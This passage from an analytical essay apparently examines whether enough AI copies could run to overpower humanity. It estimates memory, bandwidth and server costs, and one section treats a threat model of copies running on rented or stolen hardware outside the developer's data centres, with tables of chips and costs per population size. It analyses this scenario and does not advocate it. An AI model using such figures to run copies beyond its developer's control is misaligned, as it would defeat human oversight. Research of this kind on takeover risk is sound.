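The comments on devrandom's post leave much of that argument unresolved. One reader asked why a few million AIs should outcompete 8 billion people, and added that if AI research were the best use of another million minds, more people would probably be doing it already. Another expected the copies to start by improving themselves and, within a week, find ways to become smarter, cheaper to run or better at cooperating. A third thought they would behave like a large organisation, which gets more done than one person without being much smarter. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has since shown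 that about 10,000 agents together can solve a problem that mathematicians had long failed to solve. However, overpowering people would also require overcoming their resistance, which the agents did not face in producing the proof.

### Growth, shortages and smaller models

The number of copies would also grow after the first cluster was in use. If a developer's capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world, 1.4 million sessions would become 300 million in a little over four years. Epoch AI also gives a reason to expect growth to reinforce itself. In its model, output is proportional to the computing power used to run AIs multiplied by the computing power used to train them, with the latter raised to an exponent of about 1, so doubling both would quadruple output. The model assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work.

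A lasting memory shortage would delay the argument's large numbers by several years but would not rule them out. If a developer's memory grew only 50 to 60 per cent a year, the rate TrendForce expects for HBM shipments in 2027, reaching 300 million sessions would take 11 to 13 years. There could still be 80 to 150 million sessions by 2036, the date Karnofsky assumed.

A developer could also rent other companies' chips. If its AI could do any remote job, the developer could afford to outbid most other customers. On the earlier estimates, all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could run 80 to 115 million long sessions of Kimi K2.6 at once with speculative decoding. The developer might rent fewer chips for fear that someone would steal the model, and competitors with similar AIs would bid for the same chips. But that competition would not reduce the total number of AIs, because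 the chips would run AIs whoever rented them.

Better software could increase the number of copies sooner than new hardware could. If the copies were forks of one agent and each added only 10,000 tokens to the shared history, the 100,000 GPUs could run about 8 million before computation became the limit, though such forks would tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Models with smaller caches don't have this drawback. At the rate Artificial Analysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100,000 GB300 GPUs could run nearly 6 million agents with contexts of about 27,000 tokens.

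Small models also catch up with large ones. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 152 on its index of AI capabilities, close to what GPT-5 had achieved the previous August and 8 points behind GPT-5.5. If that pattern continued, a model with Kimi's memory needs would match the first human-level AI within a year or so, even if that first AI were too large to run in great numbers. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog argues that the absolute cost of running a capable model matters more than its ratio to the training cost.

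The delay also gives others time to obtain human-level AI. By the time a small model catches up, governments and rival companies could be running many AIs of their own, including for defence. Whether this would protect them depends on the fourth premise, because AIs bought for defence would strengthen the attack if they joined it.

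## A model running on a few servers outside its developer's data centres

In some threat models, AI copies run on rented or stolen hardware, out of reach of the company that trained them. The number of copies that could run this way depends partly on how many sessions a few ordinary servers can handle, and at what cost. A common AI server has eight H100s with a total of 640 GB of HBM. A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2.6, nominally takes 500 GB at 4 bits per weight. That leaves 140 GB, enough for about 30 sessions of 128,000 tokens.

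### One server against a full rack

In practice, 30 sessions would not fit. Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company, reports that Kimi K2.6's published weights take up about 595 GB, since the files also contain scaling factors and some numbers at higher precision. On eight H100s, that leaves about 45 GB, enough for at most ten long sessions, and the software needs some of that space. Hyperstack got the model running on eight H100s but limited its first test to one session of 2,048 tokens. For an earlier Kimi model of the same size, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives eight H200s as the smallest unit for long contexts. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, would have room for up to 118 long sessions of Kimi K2.6.

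The idealised server is still useful for comparing costs. The table uses the nominal 500 GB, Epoch AI's calibrated efficiencies and a rental price of $2 per H100-equivalent hour. It assumes stored caches and no speculative decoding.

| Hardware | Sessions of 128,000 tokens | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 1 | 132 | 132 | $34 |
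| Eight H100s | 13 | 36 | 470 | $9.50 |
| Eight H100s | 30 | 19 | 585 | $7.60 |
| GB200 rack | 790 | 35 | 27,700 | $3.70 |

At about the same speed per session, the server costs 2.6 times as much per token as the rack. The gap is this small because most of what the rack reads at this length is caches, which sessions cannot share.

The measured gap is larger for shorter requests. For 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* puts H200s at $0.52 per million input and output tokens when each user gets 63 tokens per second. It puts the GB200 rack at $0.058, a ninth as much, at almost the same speed. The rack figure may count only some of the chips, and SemiAnalysis' less favourable measurement of the same rack would reduce the gap to about fourfold. The GB200 is also a newer chip, which explains part of the gap.

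*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, costs 80 times as much per output token to run on eight H100s as on a cluster of 96 GPUs. In its figures, the eight H100s serve 16 users at 17 tokens per second each for $21 per million output tokens, compared with $0.26 on the cluster. The eight-GPU server in the paper is probably slower than it needs to be. SemiAnalysis measured about 22 sessions of Kimi, a larger model, at 37 tokens per second each on H200s, which have only 43 per cent more bandwidth than H100s. The paper also argues for a chip aimed at small operators, and a large cost gap supports that argument.

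### Erdil's argument for economies of scale

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (Ege Erdil, 2023) explains why large operators have this advantage. Its example is a dense model with 1.6 trillion weights at 8 bits each, spread over 20 H100s. For a single user, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips calculate at about 0.2 per cent of their maximum speed. With 100 users at once, each read of the weights produces one token for every user, and the chips could reach up to 20 per cent of their maximum speed.

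Erdil estimates that an operator needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to keep the chips busy. If each person uses the service for ten minutes a day, the operator needs at least 144,000 customers, and perhaps close to a million to provide good service at all hours. Someone running the model alone might pay a thousand times as much per token. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, but these numbers are somewhat too high, since 27 milliseconds divided by 0.05 milliseconds gives about 500 users, and the H100's ordinary 8-bit speed gives about 300.

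Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- Storing weights at lower precision reduces the reading. The reader who suggested this thought it might only shift the problem.
- Chips with more memory need fewer servers per model. One reader calculated that eight of AMD's MI300X chips, with 192 GB each, might hold GPT-4 at 4 bits and avoid slow links between servers.
- Chips could keep memory next to the arithmetic. One reader answered that startups had already lost money on large on-chip SRAM, and another asked whether that included Cerebras. Cerebras wafers do remove the need for large batches, but they cost too much per session to help a small operator.

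Another reader pointed to Etched, a startup planning chips for a single type of model. Etched expected to run batches of about 2,500, which would favour large operators even more.

Erdil's argument is weaker for a population of AI copies than for a business, because the copies do not need customers to fill a batch. Thirty agents on one server already share every read of the weights. They lose this advantage only when they are spread across servers. A thousand copies on 50 separate servers need 50 sets of weights, and each server reads its own set for just 20 sessions.

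### What mixture-of-experts models change

Erdil's example assumes that every token uses every weight. Kimi K2.6 has 384 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token, plus one that all tokens share. If the model spreads tokens evenly over the experts, the share of experts that a step reads is:

share read = 1 − (1 − 8 ÷ 384)^sessions

Every token uses about 11 billion of the weights, and the rest belong to the 384 experts. The next table compares Kimi with a dense model of the same total size, leaving out the caches.

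| Sessions | Share of experts read | Kimi K2.6, weights read per token | Dense model, weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16 GB | 500 GB |
| 10 | 19% | 10 GB | 50 GB |
| 30 | 47% | 7.9 GB | 17 GB |
| 100 | 88% | 4.4 GB | 5 GB |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB |

A session running alone reads 1,000 times as much data per token as one in a batch of 1,000 for the dense model, and 32 times as much for Kimi. Kimi's design therefore greatly narrows the cost gap between small and large batches, though large batches are still far cheaper per token.

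Older hardware shows the same pattern. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests of a model with 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active, on four AMD accelerators. A single session generated 89 tokens per second. Total output rose to 1,042 tokens per second with 32 sessions (33 each) and 1,327 with 64 (21 each). Each token therefore cost about 12 times as much with one session as with 32.

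Mixture of experts also raises the batch size needed to use all of a chip's arithmetic capacity, because each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 reaches full use with about 148 users on a dense model at 4 bits, but needs about 4,700 with DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256 experts for each token. A small operator can run such a model at a tolerable cost but leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle.

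Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts per token, but the weights of all 896 have to be in memory. In Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the weights take 1.56 TB and need 32 H100s in four servers, at a cost of $64 an hour. The server software accepted up to 49 requests at once, but the cache had space for only 140,352 tokens, enough for one 128,000-token session. Judging by the log, every chip apparently kept a full copy of the cache, so better software could fit many more sessions.

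Speed is also an obstacle on older chips. SemiAnalysis lists 35 test configurations for Kimi K3 on H200s, but no result at or above 30 tokens per second per user. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

### Single sessions on cheap chips

An expensive chip can be a poor buy for running one session of a small model. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA chips, running one session at a time at 16-bit precision. With Qwen 2.5 7B and a context of 2,048 tokens, the H100 reached 27 per cent of its rated bandwidth, while the L4, a much cheaper chip with 24 GB of memory, reached 81 per cent of its own. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

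Chen attributes the H100's low figure to the time it takes to start each of the roughly 280 small programs that make up one step. The server's main processor needs about 30 microseconds to launch each one. The L4 runs the programs slowly enough that the next is ready when it finishes, but the H100 finishes each in about 10 microseconds and has to wait.

To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence so that the chip could replay it without separate launches. In ten runs on the H100, the average step fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, while the L4 sped up by only 3 per cent. Launch delays explain only part of the H100's excess time. Reading the data at full bandwidth would take 4.6 milliseconds, so the replay removed about 3 of the 10 excess milliseconds.

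Chen then compressed the model to 4 bits on the L4. Two common software packages helped little, cutting the time per step from 62 milliseconds at 16 bits to 59 and 45. A third, tuned for this type of chip, cut it to 17.4. At Chen's rental prices of $0.30 an hour for the L4 and $3.50 for the H100, a million tokens cost about $1.45 on the L4 and $11.45 on the H100, about eight times as much, although Chen puts the ratio at about six. The comparison favours the L4, because the H100 was still running the model at 16 bits. With both at 16 bits, the L4 costs a little less than half as much per token as the H100.

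The L4's advantage shrinks as the H100 runs more sessions at once. Going from one session to four raised the H100's output 3.2-fold, which lowers its cost to about $3.60 per million tokens. If each further session added the same amount of time, the H100's cost would match the L4's $1.45 at about 22 sessions in total. The cheapest chips therefore suit isolated copies of small models better than large groups.

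L4s are also much less suitable for large models. Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill 25 of them, and the chips would have to exchange results for every token. Chen tested only models that fit on one chip, so the high bandwidth figure may not apply to a model split across many.

### Models that fit on one chip or a home computer

A smaller model avoids most of these costs. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs, cites Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model with 26 billion weights, of which 4 billion are active. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 14 GB, fits on a 16 GB graphics card and generates 85 tokens per second on consumer hardware. A 16 GB card would have only about 2 GB left for caches and working space, so running several long sessions would require a larger card.

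The largest home computers can hold more, but the memory shortage has reduced their capacity. Yuan and Long report that Apple withdrew the 128, 256 and 512 GB versions of its Mac Studio in 2026, leaving a maximum of 96 GB. The 512 GB version could hold DeepSeek-R1, which takes about 400 GB at 4 bits. The 96 GB version can hold gpt-oss-120b, which takes about 60 GB, but not DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Yuan and Long propose a chip from Skymizer that uses ordinary DRAM instead. They say that a 512 GB card costs about $19,000 and can hold DeepSeek-R1, and that a $28,000 server serves two users at 20 tokens per second each. Such hardware would make a large model affordable for one or two sessions, but the cost stays at $12 per million tokens however many servers an operator adds.

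Smaller models are less capable. Even Kimi K2.6 was about eight months behind OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's index when it came out, and models that fit on a home computer are further behind. DeepSeek's tests of V4.1-Flash and V4 Pro suggest that smaller models are especially weak on factual knowledge.

Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's best. But the best models keep improving, and developers of open models have responded by building larger ones. Kimi K2.6 fits on a server with eight H200s, but the larger Kimi K3 does not.

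Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that human-level AI could eventually need far less memory. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes assumes that researchers have by then found the right method and spent a few years making it efficient.

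Byrnes uses the human brain as an upper bound. He estimates that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, close to what the PC's RTX 4090 graphics card can do. He also estimates that it stores at most about 10 GB of learned information. The card can read that amount 100 times per second, which he thinks is probably enough for human-speed thought.

The memory estimate is the weakest part. Erdil assumes about 100 TB for the same brain, counting one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes replies that many synapses may store the same information, but in 2024 he raised his own limit to 100 GB after considering people who had memorised thousands of books. That is more than a gaming card can hold, although Byrnes kept his overall conclusion. He also says that researchers might miss an important principle of the brain and make up for it with much larger models. Today's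 most capable open models need hundreds of gigabytes or more, which fits that possibility better than it fits a mind that needs only 10 GB.

### How many servers a large population needs

A server with eight H200s can run about 20 sessions of a model the size of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second. The bandwidth estimate for long contexts with stored caches and SemiAnalysis' measurement for short requests are both close to this number. The next table uses a cost of $1.22 per chip-hour, which is the figure for a large owner in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*; renting would cost more.

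| Sessions | Servers with eight H200s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | $10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | $490 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | $490,000 |
| 300 million | 15 million | $146 million |

Memory limits would not prevent a small number of copies from running outside the developer's data centres. A thousand copies would need 400 chips, which many companies could afford, even if each token cost several times as much as on a full rack.

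A million copies would need 400,000 H200s, roughly 3 per cent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. Chips in such numbers are mostly in large data centres, whoever rents them. The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's argument would need 120 million H200s, far more than exist. That many copies could run mainly on scattered servers and home computers only if much smaller models were equally capable.
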